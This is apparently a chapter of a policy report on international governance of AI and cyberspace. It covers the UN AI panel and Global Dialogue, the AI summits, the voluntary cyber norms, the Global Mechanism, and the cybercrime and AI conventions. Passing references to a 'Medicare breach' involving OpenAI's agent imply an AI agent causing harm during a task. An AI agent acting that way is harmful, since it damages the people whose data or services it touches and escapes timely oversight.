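Both reports also warn of an evidence dilemma, but the warnings are not independent, because Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel, and the panel cites the Safety Report for the point. The UN report has wider political standing and covers poorer countries in more depth. It lacks the support of the United States, which *Time* reported had also declined to back the 2026 Safety Report.

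### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The August 2025 resolution separated scientific work from political discussion. The panel presents its evidence to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies and civil society discuss cooperation. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts the number of countries that sent delegations at 163, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts it at more than 170.

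Organizations and individuals had sent more than 1,500 written submissions. According to a release on EIN Presswire, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The submitters are not a representative sample, but the split fits the appeal of WAICO, which offers training and access. At the February vote, China's delegate had urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

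The meeting produced no negotiated text. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office, lists four areas of emerging agreement:

1. AI holds promise for development, but countries need the capacity to use it as well as access.
2. Divides in computing power, data and skills call for investment and cooperation.
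3. Governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of AI's development and use.
4. No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Few governments would dispute these points. None of them covers control of highly autonomous systems, although the panel had warned about it a week before the meeting. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) attributes the problem to universal membership, which gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also pushes it towards weak positions that every member can accept.

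The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be harder. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), these will feed into a review of the UN's digital policy in September 2027. Unlike a chair's summary, an agreed text would require governments to accept or refuse particular words, and a record of what they refuse might be the most useful result.

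### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Leaders and ministers have also met at four AI summits outside the UN. Each issued a declaration without legal force.

| Summit | What states agreed | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | The most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm, and states should study the risks together | 28 states and the EU, including the United States and China |
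| Seoul, May 2024 | States would work on shared thresholds for severe risks and link their safety institutes | 27 states and the EU at ministerial level, without China |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI should be open, inclusive and sustainable | About 60 signatories, including China and India, without the United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | States should spread AI's benefits through voluntary initiatives | More than 80 states, including the United States, China and Britain |

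The summits' focus shifted over time from danger to access. In Seoul, ministers planned to develop proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit, but the Paris declaration contained none. Sixteen companies also promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, and roughly ten had done so by spring 2025.

Britain and the United States had different objections when they refused to sign in Paris. Britain wanted more on national security and more practical detail on global governance, while Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. A year later in New Delhi, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". The United States then endorsed the summit's declaration, evidently having found nothing in the text that would constrain it.

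The network of AI safety institutes is the summits' most practical product apart from the Safety Report. Nine states and the EU launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 to develop common ways of testing models. In a first trial, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on its general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and its tendency to invent facts missing from a given text. Later exercises covered AI agents and more languages.

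The network has continued even as governments have moved away from the language of AI safety. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name too, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The work continued partly because testing models is useful to governments whether they worry about catastrophe or want reliable products. But the network cannot require companies to submit models for testing, and China is not a member.

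### Do meetings replace action?

Critics say that such gatherings let governments and companies appear busy while they avoid commitments. After the Geneva Dialogue, the UN launched the AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Stokel-Walker reported that the American and Chinese governments and civil society are not represented. The commission is modelled on one that two UN agencies set up in 2010 to promote broadband. A quarter of the world's people are still offline, which reflects poorly on that model, though nobody knows how many would be online without the broadband commission.

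Defenders of these meetings reply that no treaty is on offer. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, told the same Geneva gathering that binding global frameworks are almost unachievable in the present climate. If he is right, the meetings have displaced little. They could have displaced stronger action only if a government was ready to take it and chose talks instead, and neither the United States nor China has looked ready to slow down.

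The claim that meetings prepare action holds better for some kinds of action than for others. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, gave governments a common starting point for the climate convention they adopted two years later. Global emissions still rose for decades, because agreement on the facts did not make it cheap to burn less coal. The AI summits' lasting results are those that were given staff and a schedule, such as the yearly Safety Report and the joint tests. The promise of shared risk thresholds lapsed without either.

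On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is small enough to negotiate in detail and includes the United States and China. But it works by consensus, so President Trump, who has ruled out any brakes on AI, could reduce the compact to another statement of principles.

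The compact is also the critics' best example so far. *Business Quarter* reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. Britain could pass that bill without any other state's consent. The delay would be easier to defend if the compact produced terms that the bill could adopt, such as a reporting deadline, which was missing in the Medicare case.

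## Voluntary rules for state behaviour in cyberspace

The AI summit declarations are recent and mostly general. UN members have been negotiating over conduct in cyberspace since 1998, and by 2015 they had rules specific enough to compare with how governments behave. These rules are soft law, and the states that most often accuse each other of breaking them have endorsed them.

### From a Russian resolution to a permanent forum

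In 1998 Russia asked the UN General Assembly to take up information security. Its foreign minister warned in a letter of information weapons whose effects could compare with those of weapons of mass destruction. That December the Assembly adopted a milder resolution without a vote. It asked governments for their views on the threats and on whether international principles would help.

Governments wanted different things from such principles. *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime*, a study of why the field has so few treaties, sorts them into three groups. The United States and its European allies wanted to protect the internet as infrastructure and opposed a treaty, partly because Washington thought it led in offensive capability and did not want rules to limit that lead. Russia and China wanted a treaty mainly to constrain the American lead. They also preferred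 the term "information security", which includes control over what people read and say online. Both camps courted the third group, which included India, Brazil and South Africa.

The Assembly gave the work to a series of expert groups. Governments nominated the experts, who were usually diplomats, and a group could issue a report only if every member agreed.

| Years | Body | States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
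| 2004–05 | Expert group | 15 | No agreed report |
| 2009–10 | Expert group | 15 | Call for further talks on norms |
| 2012–13 | Expert group | 15 | Agreement that international law applies in cyberspace |
| 2014–15 | Expert group | 20 | Eleven voluntary norms |
| 2016–17 | Expert group | 25 | No agreed report |
| 2019–21 | Expert group | 25 | Guidance on how to carry out the norms |
| 2019–21 | Working group | Open to all UN members | Consensus report reaffirming the norms |
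| 2021–25 | Working group | Open to all UN members | Directory of contact points and plan for a permanent forum |

The 2016–17 group broke down over how international law applies to cyberspace. A draft would have confirmed that the laws of war cover cyber operations and that a state may defend itself against a grave enough attack. It also dealt with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a wronged state may take, within limits, to make the wrongdoer stop. Cuba's expert objected that such wording would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. The American expert, Michele Markoff, replied that some members seemed to believe their states were free to act there without limits.

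In 2018 the two camps proposed separate groups. Russia proposed a working group open to every UN member, which the Assembly approved by 119 votes to 46. The United States proposed another expert group, which passed by 138 to 12. At least 64 states must have voted for both, so many governments evidently cared more about keeping the talks going than about the format. Both groups reached consensus in 2021.

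A second working group then met until July 2025. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) counted four consensus reports and called the group one of the most efficient of its kind in UN history. Women's share of interventions rose from a third at the start to about 53% by the end, according to Australian figures recorded by Digital Watch. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair told the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and security, that the most significant result was the agreement on a permanent forum.

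### The eleven norms

The 2015 norms ask states to do the following:

1. Cooperate to make information technology more secure and to prevent harmful practices.
2. Weigh all the relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to establish who was responsible.
3. Not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts.
4. Work together against criminal and terrorist uses of technology.
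5. Respect human rights online, including privacy.
6. Not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, or impair its services to the public, contrary to international law.
7. Protect their own critical infrastructure.
8. Respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack.
9. Keep supply chains secure and try to stop the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions.
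10. Encourage people to report software flaws responsibly, and share remedies.
11. Not attack another state's computer emergency teams, or use their own teams to attack others.

The sixth norm is the most important restraint on the list, but its wording leaves several loopholes. A state breaches it only by acting contrary to its existing legal obligations, so the norm adds little where lawyers disagree about what those are. The damage must also be intentional. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, entered Ukrainian companies through an update to local accounting software and then spread worldwide. Its makers could have claimed that they never meant to stop the container terminals of the Danish shipping company Maersk. The norm also may not cover hackers who wait inside a power company's network, as Volt Typhoon did in the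 United States, because they have not yet damaged anything. Finally, each government decides for itself which of its systems count as critical.

The third norm depends on what a government knows. Under the 2021 expert report, a state that learns of a wrongful act coming from or passing through its territory should take reasonable and feasible steps to deal with it. The state is not expected to monitor all its traffic, and a notification does not by itself make it responsible. The phrase "internationally wrongful acts" is a bigger problem, because in law only states and international organizations normally commit them. Read strictly, the norm covers foreign spies who route an attack through a hijacked server, but not a gang that robs foreigners on its own behalf. It would also have done little for Australia after the Medicare breach, since nothing public suggests that the US government knew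 what OpenAI's agent was doing.

Under the eighth norm, a state under attack may ask for help with repairs, or ask the country where the attack originates to stop it. The experts had in mind situations like Estonia's in 2007. After weeks of attacks on its banks and government websites, Estonia asked Russia for legal assistance in tracing suspects, and Russia refused. The norm would have made the refusal harder to defend, but it covers only "appropriate" requests and lets each government decide which requests qualify.

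### Which norms may already be law

States remain bound by international law even when a voluntary norm covers the same conduct. The UN Charter, for example, already forbids cyber operations destructive enough to count as a use of force. States disagree about less destructive operations. France, Germany and the Netherlands hold that an operation can be unlawful simply because it violates another state's sovereignty. Britain has said since 2018 that there is no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, so more operations are lawful under its view.

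States also disagree about the third norm. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed more than forty sailors. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible, ruling that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of others. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* treats the third norm as an application of this duty, known as due diligence, and states that the 2021 expert report confirmed it. France, Germany and Japan also regard the duty as binding in cyberspace. The United States, Britain and Israel do not, or say that states have not yet done enough to establish it.

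The sceptics have the better reading of the 2021 report, because the experts placed the norm in the chapter on voluntary commitments. Britain has cited that voluntary label as a sign that no binding rule exists yet. Recording a rule as soft law can therefore weaken the claim that it was already binding, which is awkward for governments that accepted the soft version as a first step.

The eighth norm has the weakest legal basis, since general international law contains no duty to help another state repair its networks.

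### How a norm can work without penalties

*Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (2016), by the political scientist Martha Finnemore and the lawyer Duncan Hollis, gives the standard account of norms. It defines a norm as a shared expectation about the proper behaviour of actors with a given identity. In the eleventh norm, for example, the actors are states and the proper behaviour is not attacking emergency teams. This works as a norm only if governments regard such an attack as wrong, not merely unwise, and expect others to agree. A text that diplomats sign and then forget does not create that shared expectation.

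Finnemore and Hollis describe three ways in which such expectations spread. Incentives, the most familiar, include aid and training as well as penalties. Persuasion changes what a government thinks is right, perhaps by showing that an attack on one hospital's supplier can close hospitals in its own country. Socialization leads a government to adopt a group's rules because it wants to be seen as a responsible member, sometimes before it is convinced of them. In 2018, the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations subscribed in principle to the eleven norms as a bloc, though no one had threatened them.

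They also point out that parties can accept the same norm for different reasons. An American official may support the sixth norm because American infrastructure is heavily computerized and exposed, while a Russian official may support it because it might constrain a stronger rival. Such an agreement is easier to reach than one on principles, but it can break down when the two sides apply their different reasons to a new case.

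Realists would expect states to prefer norms of this kind, because a powerful state can endorse them without losing anything. The study of informality partly supports this view, since it traces the lack of a treaty to competing military and intelligence interests. But it adds that informal bodies can shape what states expect of each other even without formal rules, so the norms may still influence states without a treaty.

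### What consensus removes

When any state can block a text, the drafts tend to lose passages that some state finds embarrassing. CADE's *OEWG Chair releases Zero Draft and Rev 1 of the Final Report* compared two drafts of the working group's 2025 report. The second draft dropped a reference to the use of cyber operations alongside conventional weapons in conflicts. CADE suggests that some delegations may have thought the reference singled out particular countries or made military cyber operations look legitimate. The second draft also dropped a sentence on the blurred line between cybercrime and threats to international security.

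Both problems persisted. A year later, several delegations at the UN described a growing overlap between state operations, criminal groups and politically motivated hackers, and said that governments used such proxies so they could deny involvement. The omission of a subject from the 2025 report therefore does not necessarily mean that states consider it unimportant.

The consensus requirement also makes existing wording hard to change. Adding or removing a norm would need every state's agreement, which explains why there have been eleven since 2015. Russia has repeatedly proposed further rules, and Western governments have replied that states should first carry out the existing ones. The stalemate suits Western governments better, although it has also kept them from getting any way to check compliance.

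### The Global Mechanism

The permanent forum began work in March 2026 under the name Global Mechanism, with El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, as chair for two years. According to Global Partners Digital (2026), it runs in five-year cycles, each with two two-year phases and a review conference. Each year it holds a week-long plenary, where all decisions need consensus, and a week of thematic meetings. One thematic group deals with specific security challenges and the other with building capacity.

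States also disagreed over how to choose the facilitators who would lead these groups. According to CADE's *UN ICT security forum discusses procedures amid disagreement over facilitator roles*, López proposed to appoint them herself, taking geographic balance into account, while Russia, Iran, China and Belarus wanted all members to choose them by consensus, which would have given every state a veto. López appointed facilitators from Australia and Egypt for the first group and from Malaysia and the Netherlands for the second. Most delegations welcomed the appointments, though Nicaragua and Venezuela still objected to the method in July.

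The first substantive plenary met in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. According to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, delegates discussed threats first, then norms, international law, confidence-building and training. Several called ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, the most acute threat. Others raised concerns about undersea cables and commercial spyware. France, Japan and Brazil were among those that said AI makes it faster to find software flaws and lets less skilled attackers do more.

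Governments disagreed about where to discuss AI. Some asked the forum not to duplicate the UN's other talks on the subject. According to *Kommersant*, China's delegate complained that Western countries were discussing the most advanced models' cyber capabilities in a small group, and said all interested states should take part. A UN debate would not by itself widen access to those models, because the companies that own them decide who may use them, but excluded governments might learn from it what to prepare for.

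The forum's most practical tool is a directory of contact points, which the working group launched in 2024. Each participating government names a diplomat and a technical specialist whom others can reach during an incident, and UN staff send test messages to check that they respond. More than 100 states had joined by 2025. The directory is a confidence-building measure, a practical step that lowers the risk of one state misreading another, and it makes the right person easier to find, as Keohane's theory of regimes predicts. Russia proposed the directory, and *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), from the Russian information security association NAMIB, reports that the Russian delegation made improving it a priority in July.

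The directory connects governments only with each other, so it could have shortened the delay in the Medicare case only if OpenAI had first told the US government.

The thematic groups were due to meet for the first time in December. López had promised them a pool of outside experts and a list of guiding questions, which may help them be more specific than the plenary.

### Who may sit in the room

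Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026) report in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* that governments blocked 50 of the 92 non-governmental organizations that applied to take part in the Global Mechanism in 2026. Russia objected to 43, including universities, think tanks and security companies from several continents.

Under the procedure, one state's objection is enough to exclude an organization. The objecting state can choose whether to tell the chair the general basis of its objection. The chair may spend up to three months trying to change the state's mind, but the organization cannot formally appeal.

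Hakmeh and Kaspar argue that the people kept out often run and defend the networks under discussion. They also argue that poorer governments lose most, because rich ones can consult companies at home. The second point is persuasive, since a ministry with two cyber specialists has few other chances to question an incident responder in person. Hakmeh and Kaspar have an interest in the matter because their organizations were among those excluded, but they disclose it.

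According to *Kommersant*, Russia explained its objections by saying that participating organizations should be objective and impartial, and that some applicants had earlier made politicized judgements. Russia did not say publicly which judgements it meant in each case, so outsiders cannot test the claim. The newspaper adds that European countries also rejected some Russian organizations, but the scale was not comparable. European governments could have blocked at most seven Russian applicants, assuming Russia did not object to any of them itself.

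According to a United Nations transcript, 14 organizations asked to speak at the 22 July meeting for accredited groups and the chair gave each four minutes, so together they had less than an hour. Excluded organizations can still send written comments and hold events nearby, and the thematic groups may hear outside experts. But Hakmeh and Kaspar argue that comments on a finished draft change less than comments made while diplomats are still writing it.

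The July dispute was about access to one negotiation, and the private sector still has other ways to influence the rules. Companies set technical standards that governments later adopt. Academic projects have also shaped governments' official positions, such as the Tallinn Manuals, in which legal scholars set out how existing law applies to cyber operations.

### The treaty argument returns

The permanent forum was supposed to end the competition between Russian and American proposals. But in October 2026, Russia brought its own draft resolution on cybersecurity to the First Committee, even though López had already announced that El Salvador would present one on the forum's work. PressAfrik describes the Russian text as favouring a legally binding treaty based on national sovereignty.

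France called Russia's actions incompatible with the principles it defends at the UN. Ukraine's delegate said that Russia was controlling the Global Mechanism from outside because it could not do so from inside. Australia supported the criticism, while Iran took a milder position. Russia called the accusations unfounded and described its wording as neutral in substance and faithful to earlier UN work.

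Russia has a fair case that a treaty would be firmer than a list of voluntary norms, and the founding documents leave room to discuss new obligations. Its critics suspect that it wants a treaty because negotiations could take a decade, during which Russia could dismiss complaints about its conduct by saying that the real rules did not exist yet. They also suspect that a treaty centred on sovereignty might strengthen governments' claims to control online speech. Both suspicions would be hard to dispel while the treaty's supporters offer no way to check whether members comply.

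### What states have done since 2015

On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on all UN members to be guided by the expert report that contained the eleven norms. The same day, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian power companies and cut electricity to about 225,000 customers. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over that attack and over the NotPetya malware attack, which the White House estimated had caused $10 billion in damage. Russia denies involvement in both attacks.

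Researchers have tried to count violations, because two cases cannot show how common they are. The Council on Foreign Relations keeps a tracker of publicly known state-sponsored operations going back to 2005. It lists 34 countries as suspected sponsors and attributes 77% of the operations to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It recorded 76 operations in 2019, most of them espionage.

These totals do not measure norm violations, because the tracker may include ordinary spying, such as the theft of a ministry's emails, which none of the eleven norms bans. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), which university researchers in Germany and Austria helped to set up, also includes criminal attacks on critical infrastructure. If a gang locks a hospital out of its files, the attack belongs in such a database, but the gang's host government may have violated a norm only if it knew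 about the gang's activity.

The national shares are less reliable than they look because most of the evidence comes from American and allied security companies, which have more customers among the targets of Chinese and Russian hackers than among the targets of American ones. In *A tale of two cybers* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay also found that commercial reports neglected attacks on civil society groups, which cannot afford expensive protection. Skilled operations may never come to light. The four countries at the top of the tracker probably do hack a great deal, but the 77% figure reflects the operations that Western companies and governments detected and chose to publish.

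A rise in recorded attacks would be equally hard to interpret, because companies now look harder for attacks and report more of them. No dataset can record the attacks that governments considered and abandoned, so the count would not show whether the sixth norm had prevented any blackouts. Fear of retaliation could also have led governments to abandon such attacks.

### Failed rules or a common language for accusation

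CircleID argues that the norms have failed because states have accumulated agreed documents for decades without meaningfully changing their behaviour. Its main example is the network of fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims worldwide since 2020. The locations are known and some local authorities have protected the operators, yet no state has applied the third norm to the compounds. The strict reading of "wrongful acts" gives those governments a partial defence under that norm. The fourth norm, on cooperation against crime, is looser but plainly covers fraud, so the defence does not apply there.

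The critics' better evidence is that states that helped write the norms also appear to break them. Russia had an expert in every group, and Western governments blame it for disabling the Viasat satellite network in February 2022, an hour before its troops invaded Ukraine. The attack also cut remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. If the sixth norm restrained Russia at all, it did not do so when an attack had high military value, as one would expect from the payoffs of a collaboration problem.

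Defenders of the norms point to how governments respond after an attack. In a later article, *Beyond Naming and Shaming* (2020), Finnemore and Hollis argue that accusations can build norms, because an accuser has to say what was wrong with the conduct and others can then agree or object. Governments have begun to make such accusations in the language of the UN reports. In July 2021 the European Union, responding to the hacking of Microsoft's email servers, urged China not to allow its territory to be used for malicious activity and to take "reasonably available and feasible steps" against it. The expert group had agreed on those words only weeks earlier. When Iranian hackers disabled Albanian government services in 2022, the White House cited the norm against damaging infrastructure that serves the public.

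ICT4Peace (2026) expects the permanent forum to provide regular opportunities for such complaints, and delegates made many at the July session. The American delegate promised to name the countries responsible for threats and started with Iran, and EU members accused Russia of aggressive operations. China's delegate accused an unnamed state, clearly the United States, of openly planning to destroy other countries' critical infrastructure. Russia called the European charges fabricated. Although it is the main advocate of a binding treaty, its own complaint concerned a subject covered by the ninth voluntary norm, the hidden functions that developers build into products for intelligence services.

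Denial can support a norm, since a government that says "we did not do it" has at least not claimed a right to do it. But governments deny secret operations anyway, to avoid retaliation and protect their methods, so these denials are weak evidence that they accept the norm. If a state admitted an operation and offered a legal excuse, that would be better evidence of which rules it accepts.

Governments also tend to accuse rivals rather than allies. In October 2021 a cyberattack disabled the fuel-card system at petrol stations across Iran, and an Iranian general blamed the United States and Israel. The Western governments that later condemned Iran over Albania did not take up the complaint. They may have lacked proof of who was responsible, but a norm has more force when a government applies it to its allies, and public examples of that in cyberspace are very hard to find.

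## Binding treaties on cybercrime, AI and autonomous weapons

Russia and its critics are arguing over a cyber treaty, but making an agreement legally binding guarantees less than it seems to. A government can sign a treaty and never ratify it, or ratify it with exceptions, and some treaties contain duties so vague that almost any policy satisfies them. Governments have finished treaties on cybercrime and AI, and in November 2026 they agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. These subjects differ in how much military power states would give up by accepting a binding rule.

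### How hard is a law?

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) uses three measures of legal strength. Obligation is how firmly a rule legally binds states. Precision is how clearly the rule defines what they should do. Delegation is how much authority states give a third party, such as a court, to interpret the rule or settle disputes about it.

Law is hard when it ranks high on all three. On this scale, even a binding treaty is softer if its duties are vague or no court can rule on them.

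Hard law makes states' commitments more credible. A government that breaks a binding and precise promise has trouble excusing the breach, and a court can fill gaps that the negotiators did not foresee. States should therefore want hard law most where their partners are tempted to cheat. But hard law takes longer to negotiate and is difficult to adjust when nobody knows how a technology will develop. It also takes decisions away from governments. Abbott and Snidal call this loss a sovereignty cost and expect it to be highest in matters of national security. Military AI combines a strong temptation to cheat with a high sovereignty cost, so the theory gives reasons for both hard and soft rules.

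The table applies the measures to the texts as they stood in December 2026.

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime | High: in force | High for offences and police powers | Low: a committee of members gives guidance, and no court has automatic jurisdiction |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | High on paper: not yet in force | High for most offences, lower for safeguards | Moderate on paper: members may opt out of the court |
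| Council of Europe AI convention | High on paper, with wide exemptions: not yet in force | Low: broad principles | Low: a conference of members reviews reports |
| Geneva decision on autonomous weapons | None yet | None yet | None: members decide by consensus |

### The Budapest Convention

In May 2000 a computer worm disguised as a love letter spread from Manila to millions of machines within days. Investigators soon found a suspect, a former computing student named Onel de Guzman. Prosecutors dropped the case because no Philippine law clearly covered the act. He could not be extradited either, because extradition normally requires the act to be a crime in both countries.

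The Budapest Convention is meant to close such gaps. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in November 2001. Each party must criminalize a common set of acts, including breaking into computers, damaging data, computer fraud and distributing child sexual abuse images. It must also run a contact point that answers foreign police at any hour, and give its own police powers such as ordering a company to keep data it would otherwise delete.

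The convention took effect in July 2004, and 81 states had ratified it by 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. They include the United States, Japan, Brazil and Nigeria. Kazakhstan handed over its ratification in Strasbourg in October 2026, as LifeNews' *Казахстан укрепляет международное сотрудничество в борьбе с киберпреступностью* (2026) reported. A state outside the Council of Europe can join only if all existing parties agree to invite it.

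Russia, China and India have not joined the treaty. India has complained that it had no part in drafting the text. Russia's main objection is to an article that lets police collect data stored in another country without asking that country's government, as long as someone with lawful authority to disclose the data consents.

### One request for evidence

Suppose that criminals lock the files of a hospital in Brazil, and that Brazilian police trace the attack to a server in Germany. Both countries are parties to the Budapest Convention, so the request would go roughly as follows:

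1. Brazil's contact point asks Germany's to preserve the hosting company's records. The message describes the offence and the data, and promises that a formal request will follow.
2. German authorities order the company to keep the records for at least 60 days. The company does not hand over anything yet.
3. The records may show that the attackers reached the server through a provider in another country. Germany then quickly gives Brazil enough connection data to identify that provider, so that Brazil can send a similar request there.
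4. Brazil's central authority sends the formal request. The company must keep the records until Germany decides.
5. German authorities review the request. They may refuse if they consider the offence political, or if helping would harm Germany's sovereignty, security or other essential interests. They may also limit how Brazil uses the material.
6. If they agree, they obtain the records under German law, with a court order where the law requires one, and send them to Brazil.

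In 2014 the committee of the convention's parties found that formal requests for evidence commonly took between six months and two years. Many companies delete connection logs within weeks, so without an early order to preserve the data, there is often no evidence left to send.

### The UN convention and its slow start

The UN Convention against Cybercrime provides for a similar sequence. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026), which presents the supporters' case, highlights fast data preservation and the contact network, because ordinary legal assistance is too slow when a suspect can delete evidence with one click. A convention open to every state would extend these tools to countries that cannot or will not join the Budapest system.

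Russia proposed the new treaty, and the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 in December 2019 to start negotiations, over American and European opposition. The opponents then took part in the negotiations and changed the treaty considerably. Russia had sought to cover "extremism", "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, but the final text deals mainly with hacking and fraud. Much of the wording on computer offences closely follows the Budapest Convention. The negotiators added other offences, such as grooming children online and sharing intimate images without consent.

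The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote on 24 December 2024. It opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, and 72 parties, including the European Union, signed during the two-day ceremony. The UN Treaty Collection's *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité* listed 79 signatories in July 2026. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) puts the count at 96 by 4 December. The recent increase may be partly due to the signing deadline, which UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime, gives as 31 December 2026. States that miss it can still join later.

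The cybercrime convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect and has three. Britain, Australia, Canada and two-thirds of the EU's members have signed but not ratified it, and the United States has not signed. The UN convention against transnational organized crime also needed 40 ratifications, and it took effect less than three years after its signing ceremony in December 2000. The cybercrime convention could still succeed after a slow first year, but countries will have to ratify it much faster to match that record.

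The convention's three parties so far are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* shows that all three opted out of the clause that would let another party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. That clause is the convention's most ambitious delegation of authority. Qatar also rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, which it said conflict with Islamic law and national values. It probably objects to the exceptions these articles allow, such as for images that teenagers make of themselves, and not to punishing abuse. Russia, which proposed the treaty, also plans to ratify it with reservations, according to Meduza.

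### Surveillance and the right to refuse

Human rights groups, technology companies and the UN's human rights office criticized the convention throughout the negotiations. Their main concern is that governments can use its evidence-sharing rules for any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if nobody used a computer to commit it. Each state sets its own sentences, so a government that imprisons people for blasphemy, same-sex relations or insulting its leader could ask another state for a suspect's messages. It could also ask that state to keep the request secret, so the suspect might never learn of it. The convention requires safeguards such as independent review and a right to a remedy, but it leaves much of their content to national law.

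Supporters reply that no state has to help with persecution. A state may refuse a request if the act is not a crime under its own law, or if helping would harm its essential interests. It also need not help if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, religion, ethnic origin or sex. A separate article rules out any reading of the convention that would permit the suppression of human rights. In August 2024, Iran called for a vote to delete that article and lost by 102 to 23, with 26 abstentions.

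The supporters also rightly note that the Budapest Convention covers electronic evidence of any crime, however minor. The UN convention is narrower on paper. The larger difference is in membership, since Budapest parties choose whom to admit, while the UN convention is open to all states.

The right to refuse protects people only if the state that holds their data is willing to exercise that right. Germany could turn down a request for a dissident's emails, but two repressive governments would have no reason to refuse each other. Although they can already cooperate without a treaty, the convention would give them a standard channel and a UN text to cite. A small justice ministry that wants to refuse improper requests may also lack the staff to recognize them.

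People who look for software flaws in order to get them fixed, as the researchers at Calif did with PHP, also object to the convention. It allows states to limit the hacking offence to cases of dishonest intent but does not require them to. Azerbaijan has chosen such a limit, but its version of the offence still covers anyone who gets past security measures to obtain data. It might therefore not protect a researcher who did this to prove a flaw was real.

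Some governments already want to widen the convention through a protocol, an additional treaty that members could join separately. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe the proposals. China would criminalise intentionally spreading false information with AI, and might hold advertising and payment companies liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's draft covers extremism, offences about historical content, and any other intentional unlawful act that causes substantial harm. These proposals would restore much of what Russia failed to get in the original negotiations.

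Delegates are due to consider a protocol in January 2027, but the EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have first asked for evidence of a gap that existing law cannot fill. The convention needs at least 60 parties before its members can consider adopting a protocol, so critics have time to organize, though their access may be limited. In January 2026 governments failed to agree on how far non-governmental groups may take part in the members' future conference, and Anjum and Abdalla report that some proposals would restrict references to particular countries. Under such a rule, a human rights group could attend but might not be able to name a government that had misused the convention.

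### The AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, adopted in May 2024, is likewise open to states outside Europe. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), it applies to AI systems from design to withdrawal and aims to keep their use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Parties to the convention must assess the risks of AI systems, keep enough information for people to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights, and provide ways to complain. They must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses that are incompatible with human rights. But each government chooses how to meet these obligations. For example, the convention calls for "adequate" transparency, which could mean a detailed public register in one country and a short website notice in another.

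Negotiators of the Council of Europe's AI convention disagreed sharply over how to treat private companies. They settled on rules that apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the EU will apply the principles, mainly through its AI Act, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. Those measures must suit the convention's purpose, but no court or regulator has authority over the parties to decide whether they do.

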